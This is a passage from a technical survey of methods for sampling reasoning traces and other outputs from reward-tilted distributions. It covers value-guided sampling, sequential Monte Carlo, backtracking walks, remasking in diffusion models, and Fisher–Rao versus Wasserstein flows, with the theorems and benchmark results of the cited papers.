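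Zhao and colleagues also show that the weights at a given step vary least when the proposal q is proportional to π₀(v | p) ψ̂(pv), which is the exact rule with ψ̂ in place of ψ. A suitably built network can compute ψ̂(pv) for every token v in the vocabulary at once. With this proposal, the weight doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws. It equals the average of ψ̂(pv) over the base model's distribution for the next token v, divided by ψ̂(p), so it differs from 1 only where ψ̂ doesn't satisfy the recursion.

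One way to train ψ̂ is to let the base model complete many prefixes and fit ψ̂ to the resulting values of exp(r/β). Another is to penalise violations of the recursion. Zhao and colleagues proposed a contrastive method, which raises ψ̂ on prefixes of traces from π* and lowers it on prefixes that the current ψ̂ makes too probable. This method needs samples from π*, which can come from rejection sampling if it accepts samples often enough, and otherwise from sequential Monte Carlo with the current ψ̂. Their 2024 experiments covered undesirable outputs, reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling gaps in text. The results are evidence that learned values can steer a language model, but not that learned values improve its reasoning.

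The same framework provides a test of how close the sampler's output is to π*, which short Markov chains lack. The average logarithm of the estimated Z from ordinary runs is a lower bound on log Z. If one trace in the population is an exact sample from π*, and every resampling step keeps a copy of it, the average is an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and π*. The test requires an exact sample, which is hardest to get on the problems where the test would be most useful.

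### Estimating the value by rollouts

A rollout is a completion generated only to see how a prefix might turn out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, estimate ψ from rollouts during sampling instead of training a value function. Their method, energy-guided test-time scaling, divides a response into a few stretches. For each stretch, the model writes M candidate continuations and completes each one K times. The sampler averages exp(r/β) over the K completions and picks a candidate with probability proportional to that average. With a single stretch and β approaching zero, this becomes best-of-n.

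The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues prove that if scores are bounded and every estimate of ψ has an error of at most ε, then the distance between their output distribution and π* is at most of order I/√M + Iε for I stretches. With K rollouts, ε is of order 1/√K, but the constants grow exponentially as β falls.

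That growth reflects a real problem. At β = 0.25, the toy target starts with "def" 85 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of D. Three rollouts from "def" miss D 95 per cent of the time, and the estimate of ψ is then 1, while the true value is about 2,700. The sampler would nearly always choose "import". Rollouts come from the base model, so they miss rare successes just as independent samples do.

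The experiments scored a completion 1 if its final answer matched the majority vote and 0 otherwise, without using an external verifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and average time relative to a single ordinary response. Each accuracy figure is the best a method reached within a time limit, which favours methods with more settings to tune.

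| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.0 | 89.4 | 34.3 | 58.5 | 1 |
| Best-of-n | 65.2 | 94.1 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 5.2 |
| Power sampling | 70.8 | – | 28.8 | 71.9 | 41.8 |
| ETS | 72.4 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 71.3 | 7.4 |
| ETS, rollouts from a smaller model | 66.2 | 91.8 | 38.9 | 68.9 | 5.3 |
| GRPO | 69.2 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 65.9 | 1 |

ETS beat best-of-n by 7 points on MATH500 and 4 on HumanEval and matched it on GSM8K and GPQA, but it took about 40 per cent longer. The faster version, which reweights rollouts from a smaller model, took about the same time as best-of-n and had nearly the same average accuracy, 66.5 against 66.3 per cent. But when Li and colleagues compared methods across a range of time budgets on HumanEval, ETS benefited more from extra time, while best-of-n got worse with more samples.

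*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines rollouts with a population of 16 particles. Process reward models score partial solutions in mathematics and science, while unit tests and a syntax check score partial programs. Most of the time, the sampler weights particles by these scores alone, without accounting for what might follow. After resampling, it proposes a new ending block for each duplicated particle with a low score, then accepts or rejects the block using a Metropolis–Hastings step that includes values estimated from two rollouts.

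With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 79.0 per cent on MATH500 and 87.8 on HumanEval. Without the last stage, the same particle method and reward models scored 71.0 and 78.7. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain on MATH500 was smaller, from 75.6 to 78.2. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit the gains to looking ahead, but the simpler method lacks both the rollouts and the Metropolis–Hastings moves, so either could be responsible. More particles alone do not seem to explain the gains. On 82 HumanEval tasks, the simpler method levelled off at 73 per cent however many particles it had, while the full method reached 94 per cent at about 144,000 tokens per problem.

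### How small errors compound

Consider a sampler that keeps only one trace and follows the next-token rule with ψ̂ in place of ψ, rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add to one. Write A(p) for the base model's average of ψ̂ one token after p. If the final scores are exact, the sampler returns a trace y with probability proportional to

π*(y) × the product of ψ̂(p)/A(p) over every prefix p of y

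Each ratio in the product is 1 if ψ̂ obeys the recursion. This is why Rohatgi and colleagues find that errors do not build up when ψ̂ is the exact value function for a slightly wrong score. A network that learns each value by regression is not guaranteed to obey the recursion exactly. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000.

They give an example with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. The base model chooses among them uniformly, and a sequence is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Under π*, each token is therefore *a* or *b* with equal probability. Suppose ψ̂ is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10 per cent. The sampler then chooses *a* 52.4 per cent of the time. The total variation distance from the target grows with length, from about 0.19 for sequences of 100 tokens to 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

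Errors can also come from delay. In a second example, ψ̂ gives each prefix the value that its predecessor should have had. It then gives no information about which token to add next, so the sampler reproduces the base model. But the value does show, one step late, whether the previous token was a good choice. A sampler that could backtrack could use this information.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, value-guided sampling with backtracking (VGB), is a random walk on the tree of all prefixes. From prefix p, the walk considers these moves:

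- back to the previous prefix, with weight ψ̂(p);
- forward to pv, with weight π₀(v | p) ψ̂(pv), for each token v.

At each step, the algorithm stays where it is with probability one half, which is needed for the proofs. Otherwise it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. For complete traces, ψ̂ equals the verifier's exact value, exp(r/β). The algorithm generalises a walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling from large combinatorial sets.

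If we multiply the weights at each prefix by its base probability, the forward move from p to pv has weight π₀(pv) ψ̂(pv), and so does the move back. The process is therefore a random walk on a graph with fixed edge weights, and in the long run it visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges. A complete trace y has only one edge, with weight π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), so the walk visits complete traces in proportion to π*, no matter how wrong ψ̂ is on unfinished ones.

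In the three-token example, a prefix ending in *a* is overrated, so the backward weight is slightly larger than the total forward weight, and 51 per cent of the walk's moves from that prefix are backward. From a prefix ending in *b*, 49 per cent are. These small differences undo the bias towards *a*.

The drawback is extra computation. With perfect values, forward and backward moves are equally likely, so the walk needs about T² moves to finish a trace of T steps. That is 400 moves for a solution divided into 20 blocks, but a million for a solution of 1,000 single tokens. A sampler that used the same perfect values and never went back could write those tokens in 1,000 moves.

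Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem assumes that final scores are exact and that ψ̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of ψ at every unfinished prefix. After on the order of T²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) moves, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete trace with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T). Conditional on the walk being at a complete trace, its distribution is within total variation distance δ of π*. Repeating the walk until it ends at a complete trace takes on the order of T³ moves in total, and making the walk stay longer at complete traces reduces this to order T². The error ε can stay constant, at 0.1 or even 1, however long the trace.

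A bound that holds at every prefix is hard for a trained network to meet. Their second theorem requires only that ψ̂/ψ and ψ/ψ̂ each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from π*, at every length, and it does not need exact final scores. Its guarantee is correspondingly weaker. After on the order of T⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ moves, the walk produces each trace with at least δ/(48T(1 + ε)²) times its target probability, except for a set of traces whose total target probability is at most δ. For 20 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 1/21,600, so one would have to run the walk many times and select among the results.

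Even this assumption concerns prefixes from π*, whereas networks usually learn values from the base model's traces. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can succeed given only a small average relative error on the base model's prefixes. This is presumably because, as in the coverage results for best-of-n, a scorer can be accurate on typical traces and wrong on those that are rare under the base model but likely under π*. They leave open when ordinary training meets the conditions of their theorems.

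The experiments with VGB are small. On the three-token task with trained values, VGB stayed closer to the target than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, both methods returned only valid tests, but VGB matched the target's distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, a difference of a little over two standard errors. The methods were about equal on the types of objects in the tests and on the number of distinct tests. In a third task, the same model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e", using a crude, untrained ψ̂, and GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent. The implementation stopped at the first complete trace instead of after a fixed number of moves, which can bias the output, and in most tasks VGB needed more computation than the other methods. None of the experiments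 involved mathematical reasoning.

### How accurate a step scorer must be

Zhu and Lu study the same problem using the ratio ψ̂(p)/A(p), and they call its distance from 1 the Bellman error. Their main results assume that this ratio lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε at every prefix, and that no step changes ψ̂ by more than a factor of L. A step can be a whole sentence, so T may be a few dozen even for a long solution.

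Under the first assumption, they show that step-by-step sampling with ψ̂ comes within total variation distance 2Tε of the target, a bound that becomes useless once ε reaches 1/(2T). They also prove a lower bound on the work needed by any method that draws steps from the base model, looks up ψ̂ and returns only traces it has sampled. In the worst case, such a method needs work of order (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to get within distance 1/3 of the target. Ignoring constants, for 100 steps this is 2 at ε = 0.01, 575 at ε = 0.1 and 5 × 10¹¹ at ε = 0.5. Approximate scorers therefore stop requiring exponential work when their error falls to order 1/T.

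Sequential Monte Carlo meets this limit up to constants in the exponent. Zhu and Lu prove that, with the base model as the proposal, L⁶T(1 + ε)^(6(T−1))/(2δ) particles are enough to get within δ of the target. For 20 steps, L = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that is 1.7 million particles, about 100,000 times as many as Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used. The theorem shows that the particle method scales polynomially when ε is of order 1/T, but it doesn't help in choosing K. Zhu and Lu also feed complete traces from step-by-step sampling into a Metropolis–Hastings chain. The computation this requires is proportional to log(1/δ) rather than 1/δ, so it is better when the output must be very close to the target.

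The lower bound is consistent with the theorem for VGB, which tolerates a constant ε, because the two results use different definitions of error. Rohatgi and colleagues compare ψ̂ with the true value, while Zhu and Lu compare it with its own average one step later. A local error of ε at every step can accumulate to a factor of (1 + ε)^T in the value of an early prefix, and Zhu and Lu's worst cases rely on this accumulation. If ε is at most 1/T, the accumulated factor is at most e, about 2.7, and the condition for VGB also holds. The converse fails in the three-token example, where the local error is about 5 per cent at every length, so Zhu and Lu's bounds grow exponentially with T while the bound for VGB stays polynomial.

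One practical way to test a step scorer is to compare its value for a prefix with its average value over several sampled next steps. This test needs no answer key and can reveal an inconsistent scorer, but it can't show that a consistent scorer is correct.

### Revising any position

VGB can only delete the most recent token, so to fix a mistake at token 10 of a 1,000-token trace, it must first erase the 990 tokens that follow. Masked diffusion models start with every position masked and reveal tokens in any order, so a sampler can mask one wrong token again and leave the rest in place. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) extends the backtracking walk to these models.

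Each move reveals a masked position or masks a revealed one. The weights again depend on estimated values, with a correction for the number of positions available to reveal or mask. Jeon and colleagues show that without this correction, the walk can take exponentially long to converge. A parameter λ controls how the walk chooses positions to mask. At λ = 0, it chooses uniformly at random. A higher λ makes it more likely to mask a token whose removal raises the value of what remains, since such a token is probably a mistake.

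If final scores are exact, then for any λ the walk visits complete sequences in proportion to π* in the long run. The result on speed further assumes that ψ̂ is within a factor κ of the true value at every reachable unfinished state and lies between fixed positive limits m and M. If each move changes one position, the walk on sequences of length n then converges in on the order of (M/m)^(2λ) κ⁴n² moves, up to logarithmic factors.

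The theorem gives a useful quadratic bound mainly at λ = 0, which involves no search for mistakes. At λ = 1 the bound contains the square of M/m, and true values can differ greatly between an empty sequence and a nearly finished one. In the three-token example with n = 32, M/m is at least about 290,000 if the values are accurate. Jeon and colleagues regard the limits m and M as mild because implementations usually clip the values, but clipping would reduce the ratio only by making κ large.

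They also tested a version with momentum, which tends to keep revealing or keep masking instead of alternating. If ψ̂ is accurate to within a factor of 1 + O(1/n) and the momentum is strong enough, this version reaches its first complete sequence in a number of moves proportional to n instead of n². The table gives success rates in per cent. In the three scientific tasks, the goal is to generate molecules or DNA in the base model's top 5 per cent by a predicted property, or proteins that hold a given structure within a small error. The walks had a budget matched to 16 full samples.

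| Method | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 92.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 99.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Value guidance without remasking | 86.9 | 39.1 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| Remasking walk | 92.0 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 62.0 |
| Remasking walk with momentum | 100.0 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 82.0 |

Going back helped on every task, since guidance without it did worse than both walks. On Sudoku and DNA, guidance without going back was either barely better than ordinary sampling or worse. But the plain walk lost to best-of-16 on three of the four tasks, and only the version with momentum beat best-of-16 on all four. For Sudoku, ψ̂ was 1 if the grid had not yet broken a rule and 0 otherwise. It can therefore give a 1 to a grid that is already impossible to complete, so the theorem on speed does not cover the perfect score on Sudoku.

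The walk can also start from a finished sequence with a low score and repair it. Starting from failed outputs, it raised the success rate on proteins to 97.7 per cent, compared with 82.0 for the best method that started from scratch. The momentum version raised the rate on DNA from 70.5 to 88.5 per cent. Jeon and colleagues then tested both kinds of walk on repairing sequences of brackets. The left-to-right walk fixed 26 per cent of the sequences, or 81 per cent with momentum. The walk that could mask any position fixed 99 per cent, in about 30 moves each.

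## Reweighting samples and moving them

Every method for approaching the tilted distribution π* changes how much probability each trace has, changes the traces themselves, or does both. Best-of-n is an example of the first kind, since it can only discard a faulty sequence and choose another, whereas a masked diffusion model can repair the sequence in place. Both approaches can reach the same distribution, but either can take many orders of magnitude more computation than the other.

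### Changing probabilities

Start from the base model and lower the temperature gradually. It is easier to follow the reciprocal, t = 1/β, which starts at zero and rises. At each moment the tilted distribution is π(y) = π₀(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z. Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to t. The exponential contributes r(y), and log Z contributes minus the average score, so

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

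Traces that score above average gain probability and those that score below it lose probability, in proportion to their current probability. In the toy example, programs A to D pass 0, 1, 2 and 3 tests, and the average is 0.51. A initially loses 0.31 per unit of t, and D gains 0.025. E also passes three tests, but it gains only 0.0000025 because its base probability is one in a million. Reweighting doesn't change the programs themselves, and a trace with zero probability stays at zero.

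Multiplying both sides by r(y) and summing over all traces shows that the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. For the toy programs, this rate is 0.49 at the start and 0.86 when β reaches 1. For a pass/fail checker with pass rate P, the rate is P(1 − P), so the average rises slowly when nearly every trace fails and not at all when every trace fails.

Mathematicians call this a Fisher–Rao flow. It is steepest descent on a whole distribution, where the steepest direction depends on the metric used to measure distance between distributions. The Fisher–Rao metric measures relative changes in probability and ignores how similar the traces are. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Optimization via Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow*, describe the flow as teleporting mass. They simulate it with a population of points, duplicating points with below-average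 energy and deleting those with above-average energy, much like the resampling step of sequential Monte Carlo.

### Moving points

Langevin dynamics needs points in a continuous space and an energy with a slope. Each step moves a point x downhill and adds noise:

x_new = x − h U′(x) + √(2h) ξ

Here h is the step size and ξ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The noise keeps points from settling permanently at a local minimum of U, and with small enough steps, their long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−U). If U is the total energy, −log π₀ − r/β, that distribution is π*.

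Ren and colleagues explain that the distribution of Langevin points also follows the steepest descent of the KL divergence from the target, but under a different distance, with the length of a step measured by Wasserstein distance. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other.

Wasserstein distance and KL divergence can differ greatly. If a bell curve is shifted by 5 units, the Wasserstein distance between the original and the shifted curve is 5, however narrow the curve is. The KL divergence is 12.5 nats if the standard deviation is 1, and 50 nats if it is 0.5, because narrower curves overlap less.

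### A bell curve tilted to mean 5

Let the base distribution be a standard normal, the score be r(x) = 5x, and β = 1. The energy is x²/2 − 5x plus a constant, so the tilted distribution is a normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.

By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the divergence of 12.5 nats means that reweighting needs on the order of exp(12.5), or about 270,000, base draws. This figure is optimistic, because half of the target's probability lies above 5, and a batch of 270,000 draws has a 93 per cent chance of containing nothing above 5. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* quotes a precise version of the theorem, which takes around 10¹⁴ draws to guarantee an average relative error of about 31 per cent in the estimate of Z. The number is so large because the log-ratio of the two densities varies so much under the target.

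Langevin dynamics gets close to the target in 30 steps. The slope of the energy is x − 5, so a step of size 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining gap on average. After 30 steps the mean is 5 × (1 − 0.9³⁰), or about 4.8. The variance settles near 1.05 instead of 1 because the step size is finite, and a Metropolis–Hastings correction can remove this error. If a second coordinate also has to shift by 5, the divergence doubles and reweighting needs on the order of 7 × 10¹⁰ draws. Langevin dynamics still takes 30 steps, since both coordinates move at once.

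*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests tempering, which reweights samples through a series of distributions between the starting one and the target. If the target is a standard normal shifted by 5 units, five shifts of 1 unit have a divergence of only 0.5 nats each. But this works only if the points move between stages. Resampling alone just copies the original points, and the largest of 270,000 standard normal draws is typically about 4.6, which is below the target's mean of 5.

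### Peaks that are far apart

Moving samples sometimes works worse than reweighting them. Suppose the base distribution has two equal peaks, at −10 and 10, each with standard deviation 1, and the score is 2 for positive points and 0 for negative ones. At β = 1 the target puts 88 per cent of its probability on the right-hand peak. Reweighting works well here, since 100 base draws are worth about 63 direct draws from the target. Langevin dynamics in practice doesn't reach the target. The score is flat everywhere except at zero, and the density at zero is lower than at the peaks by a factor of about 10²¹, so points that start near the left-hand peak stay there.

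Ren and colleagues combine the two flows by alternating Langevin steps with duplication and deletion. They prove that one version of their method converges exponentially, even when the energy has several valleys, provided that the starting distribution is everywhere at least a fixed fraction of the target. A finite population doesn't meet that condition, because it gives zero probability to every point it lacks. They applied the method to optimising several conflicting objectives at once, but the sampler of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues follows a similar pattern for reasoning traces, resampling them and then rewriting weak copies.

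### A penalty on distance

Langevin dynamics reaches π* by moving points, so its destination is the same as that of reweighting. A more radical change is to replace the KL penalty in the objective with a penalty on transport. One then maximises the average score minus λ times the cost of moving the base distribution to the new one. Since each base sample's destination affects only its own share of the score and the cost, the optimum sends every sample x to the point y that maximises

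r(y) − λ × cost(x, y)

For the bell curve, with λ = 1 and half the squared distance as the cost, the best destination for x is x + 5. This gives a normal distribution with mean 5, identical to the tilted one, but the two methods don't agree in general. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, illustrate the general case with a base distribution that has equal peaks at −2 and 2 and a score that falls with the squared distance from 2. Tilting cuts the left-hand peak's share from 50 to 11 per cent and shifts its centre only to about −1.5. Transport keeps the share at 50 per cent and halves every point's distance from 2, which moves the left-hand peak to zero, where the base density is only about 3 per cent of its height at the peaks.

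Something similar would happen to the toy programs. Suppose that E is a one-token correction of A, that no other program is close to a better one, and that the penalty for one edit is smaller than the gain from three passed tests. The transport optimum then moves all of A's 60 per cent to E, whereas the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives E a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Someone who wants a working program may well prefer the transport optimum, but the resulting distribution is about 8 nats from the base model and does not depend on E's base probability.

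*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) turns the idea into Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, a method for training image generators. These generators turn random noise into an image along a learned path, and the method penalises steering away from that path. The paper compares the exact optima in one dimension, using a standard normal base and a bell-shaped reward centred at K with a maximum of 1. The table gives the average reward.

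| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| KL penalty | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Transport penalty | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Transport gains most where the base distribution has little probability. But the comparison multiplies the reward by 7 in both cases, even though the KL penalty is in nats and the transport penalty is in squared distance, so the two methods aren't on an equal footing. With a larger multiplier, the KL version could reach 0.55 as well. One difference holds whatever the multiplier: transport can change the relative probability of two points with equal scores, and tilting can't.

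So far the evidence for the method comes from images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the fine-tuned model scored 0.319 on the preference model that supplied its reward, compared with 0.214 for the original model and 0.307 for the best competing method. That competitor scored higher than the fine-tuned model on two preference models not used in training. In a text-to-image test, the method matched the peak reward of a leading KL-based method with about 1/47 of the computation, not counting preparing a suitable starting model. The large experiments used a simplified reward gradient that the optimality theorem doesn't cover.

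### When a tilt is tractable

Sampling can be infeasible even when the slope is available. The cleanest results concern diffusion models of continuous data, which start from noise and remove it gradually. At each noise level, the network gives the slope of the log-density of the noised data. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) study when such a model can be tilted efficiently, assuming exact slopes and bounded data.

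Linear rewards are always tractable. For a reward v·x at noise level s, the slope of the tilted distribution at x is

v/√(1 − s²) + the base model's slope at the point x + s²v/√(1 − s²)

The sampler therefore evaluates the original network at a shifted point and adds a constant. This works for the bell curve, even though the curve is not strictly bounded. Its base slope is −x at every noise level, so with v = 5 the formula gives 5√(1 − s²) − x, which is the slope of a normal centred at 5√(1 − s²), as it should be.

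Sampling from the tilted distribution can be intractable even when the reward only penalises the square of a single weighted sum. The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of d whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Each number gets a sign, +1 or −1, for its group, and the base model chooses the signs at random. The reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the signed total. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on such splits, so an efficient sampler would solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard. This holds even though the base model is trivial and its slopes are easy to compute. Moitra and colleagues note that the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers.

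The problem becomes easy if the sign is reversed, so that the tilt favours large values of u². The identity exp(u²/2) = average of exp(uZ), for a standard normal Z, then turns the tilt into a mixture of linear tilts, each of which can be sampled. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* extends this to other convex (upward-curving) rewards by building them from linear pieces. The work grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the reward varies. For a moderately steep reward, the bound on the number of pieces might be 21 for one direction and 9,261 for three.

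A transport penalty reverses which rewards are hard to handle. Concave rewards, which curve downwards, are tractable because finding each sample's best destination is a standard convex optimisation problem. Convex quadratic rewards can be hard. The choice between a KL and a transport penalty therefore affects which verifiers one can use, as well as which distribution one gets.

### Getting a direction from weights

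Reweighting and moving are less separate than the two flows suggest, because weighted samples can reveal a slope. Take a point z, draw standard normal vectors ε, and give each perturbed point z + σε the weight exp(r/β). The smoothed weight at z is the average of these weights. Differentiating the normal density shows that

gradient of the log smoothed weight = (weighted average of ε) / σ

In the bell-curve example the score is 5x. With σ = 0.1, the weighted average of ε is 0.5, and dividing by 0.1 recovers the slope of 5. The calculation uses only scores, so it works when the verifier is a black box.

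It can estimate a slope even where the score is flat, as long as some samples reach a region where the score differs. Suppose a point passes if it lies above 1, and we start at zero with σ = 0.5 and a β so low that only passing points carry weight. About 2.3 per cent of the perturbed points pass, their average ε is 2.37, and the estimated slope is 4.7, which correctly points toward the passing region. But with 20 perturbations, there is a 63 per cent chance that all of them fail, and the estimate is then pure noise. With σ = 0.1, a pass would essentially never happen.

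Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, applied this to language models in October 2025. A pre-logit is the vector from which a model computes the logits for its next token. Their method adds a random perturbation to the pre-logit at every position:

1. Draw 32 sets of perturbations around a current mean, which starts at zero, and generate a response from each by always taking the most probable token.
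2. Weight each response by exp(r/β), with a correction for the mean no longer being zero.
3. Replace the mean with the weighted average of the perturbations.

After 32 rounds, the method returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses. The first update is a gradient step of size σ² on the log of the smoothed weight. With a single round and β approaching zero, the method becomes best-of-n over perturbed responses, so the same scores can be used either to select a response or to shift the next batch.

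The tests used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, two reward models and two sets of preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In all 12 combinations, the method reached a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-1,024. It was behind in the early rounds and overtook later, as one would expect if the direction helps. GPT-4 judged 100 pairs of responses in each of three trials. It preferred the method's responses more often in nine combinations, less often in one, and equally often in two. The gains in judged quality were smaller and less consistent than the gains in reward. None of the main comparisons involved reasoning.

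The method also probably does not follow a gradient closely. For a 128-token response from Llama-3-8B, it perturbs about 520,000 numbers. If the score were linear in them, a direction estimated from 32 samples would typically have a cosine of about 0.008 with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect agreement. The update probably works by drifting towards the best responses found so far.

Weights can guide image generators too. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow*, train a second network to compare the generator's images with reward-weighted ones, and use the comparison to move the generator's output, with a penalty on squared distance. The reward enters only as a weight, so it need not be differentiable and can be, for example, the size of a compressed file. In theory the flow converges quickly to the tilted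 distribution if that distribution has a single, well-rounded peak, which they concede is generally not the case. In practice they weight images from the current model rather than the original, which makes the target sharper as training goes on, because tilting an already tilted distribution amounts to lowering β.

### What a direction needs

A score can indicate how to change a trace only if we can define which traces are near each other, scores vary informatively among nearby traces, we can estimate the slope well enough to use it, and the moves end in valid reasoning. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

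Distance between samples is hard to define. In *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026) match each generated image to high-reward ones and move it partway towards them. Their method raised a 1.6-billion-parameter generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match detailed prompts, from 0.73 to 0.80. They measure distance between the outputs of a visual encoder because pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. The problem is worse for text. A sampler that measured distance by counting edits would place a proof closer to a copy made invalid by inserting "not" than to a valid copy with every variable renamed.

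Scores may also be the same for all nearby traces. *FlowBalance* (Huang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models on groups of sampled solutions, and a group provides no training signal if all its solutions get the same verdict. If 1 per cent of solutions pass, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no pass. To get more detail, the method gives a copy of the model extra information, such as a reference solution, and has it score each token. But the copy can be confident about a trace that fails, so the method reverses its scores on traces that do worse than their group's average. Tripling the weight of these token scores lowered results on the 2024 AIME competition from 89.3 to 86.0. So a score can vary from token to token and still give little information about which change would help.

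An accurate score can have a useless slope. Suppose the true score is 5x and a learned scorer returns 5x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its error never exceeds 0.01, and it ranks any two points correctly if they are more than 0.004 apart, but its slope swings between −5 and 15. The error would hardly affect best-of-n, while a method that follows the exact slope would go the wrong way at a third of all points. In this case the weighted estimate does better than the exact derivative, because perturbations of size 0.1 average the ripples away.

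Finally, a move can raise the score but produce a meaningless answer. For example, the numbers 3, 1 and 1 can't be split into two groups with equal sums, because their total is odd. The signs (1, −1, −1) give a signed total of 1. A transport method with a small penalty on distance moves them to roughly (0.73, −1.09, −1.09), which brings the signed total to zero but doesn't correspond to any split. Transport makes this kind of problem easy partly by allowing such answers. Gradient methods for text run the same risk when they move a hidden state to a value that no actual text would produce.

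### Shuffling the traces

To see which methods depend on these conditions, suppose we keep each pair of base probability and score intact but randomly reassign the pairs to traces, and can still sample from the shuffled base model. Best-of-n returns different texts with the same scores, because it selects by score alone. Importance sampling, rejection sampling and Markov chains that propose a fresh trace at every step are also unaffected. Z, the KL divergence and the coverage coefficient don't change either. If we cut the number line of the bell-curve example into tiny cells and shuffle them, reweighting still needs on the order of 270,000 draws, but Langevin dynamics no longer has a slope to follow.

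Local methods lose their advantage when the scores are shuffled among the traces. In the earlier ten-step example, each step has one right and one wrong option, and all 1,024 possible traces are equally probable. When the score counted the steps before the first mistake, a chain that kept prefixes found the correct solution after 58 proposals on average. After a shuffle, the best trace is equally likely to be any of those not yet examined, so any method that scores one trace at a time must examine about 512 different traces on average to find it, however it chooses them.

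For a pass/fail checker with a single correct trace, the shuffle changes only which trace is correct. That explains why keeping prefixes didn't reduce the number of proposals in that case. Similarly, a password guess with the first half right fails in the same way as any other wrong guess.

The situation is better when correct traces resemble one another. Suppose that 64 of the 1,024 traces pass and that they are exactly the ones with the first four steps right. After a correct first step, 12.5 per cent of completions pass, and after a wrong one, none do. Twenty rollouts from the correct opening include at least one pass 93 per cent of the time, so a sampler can usually tell the two openings apart. After a shuffle, about 6 per cent of completions pass from either opening, and 20 rollouts reveal almost nothing. A pass/fail checker can therefore supply a direction through averages over many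 completions, even though no single verdict contains one. (An exact value function, recomputed after the shuffle, would still guide the sampler perfectly. What the shuffle destroys is any cheap way of estimating it.)

Shared prefixes are useful to the extent that an opening predicts the outcome. The choice of method in a proof seems likely to predict it, but a restatement of the problem seems less likely to, because good and bad solutions both start that way.

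Step scores can add more because they show where a trace goes wrong. In the ten-step example, suppose a step scorer identifies the first mistake and the sampler always regenerates from there. The model makes one mistake, on average, for every correct step, and each mistake takes one proposal to redo, so the sampler needs 10 proposals on average instead of 58. With only two options at each step, locating the mistake also determines the correction. Real text offers thousands of options, and the sampler still has to draw the replacement from the base model. The scorer must also locate the mistake correctly. If it always flagged the step after the mistake, the sampler would keep the mistake and never reach a correct solution.

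## Gradients through text and hidden states

A learned scorer might be able to suggest a replacement for a faulty step as well as locate it. Because the scorer is a neural network, ordinary training software can calculate how its output changes with each number in its input. But text does not consist of numbers that can change by a small amount.

### Why tokens have no slope

A network represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a table by a vector that has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network's output is differentiable with respect to that vector. But only vectors with a single 1 represent text, and a small step from one of them can't reach another.

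Suppose a solution contains "×" where it needs "+", and a scorer returns 0 for the text with "×" and 1 for the text with "+". Let p be the weight on "+" and 1 − p the weight on "×". For p between 0 and 1, the score depends on how the network treats mixtures of tokens, which were not in its training data. If the score is p, the slope at "×" is 1, which correctly points towards "+". If the score is 3p² − 2p, the two real texts still score 0 and 1, but the slope at "×" is −2, which points away from "+". Two scorers can therefore give the same score to every possible text and still have gradients that point in different directions.

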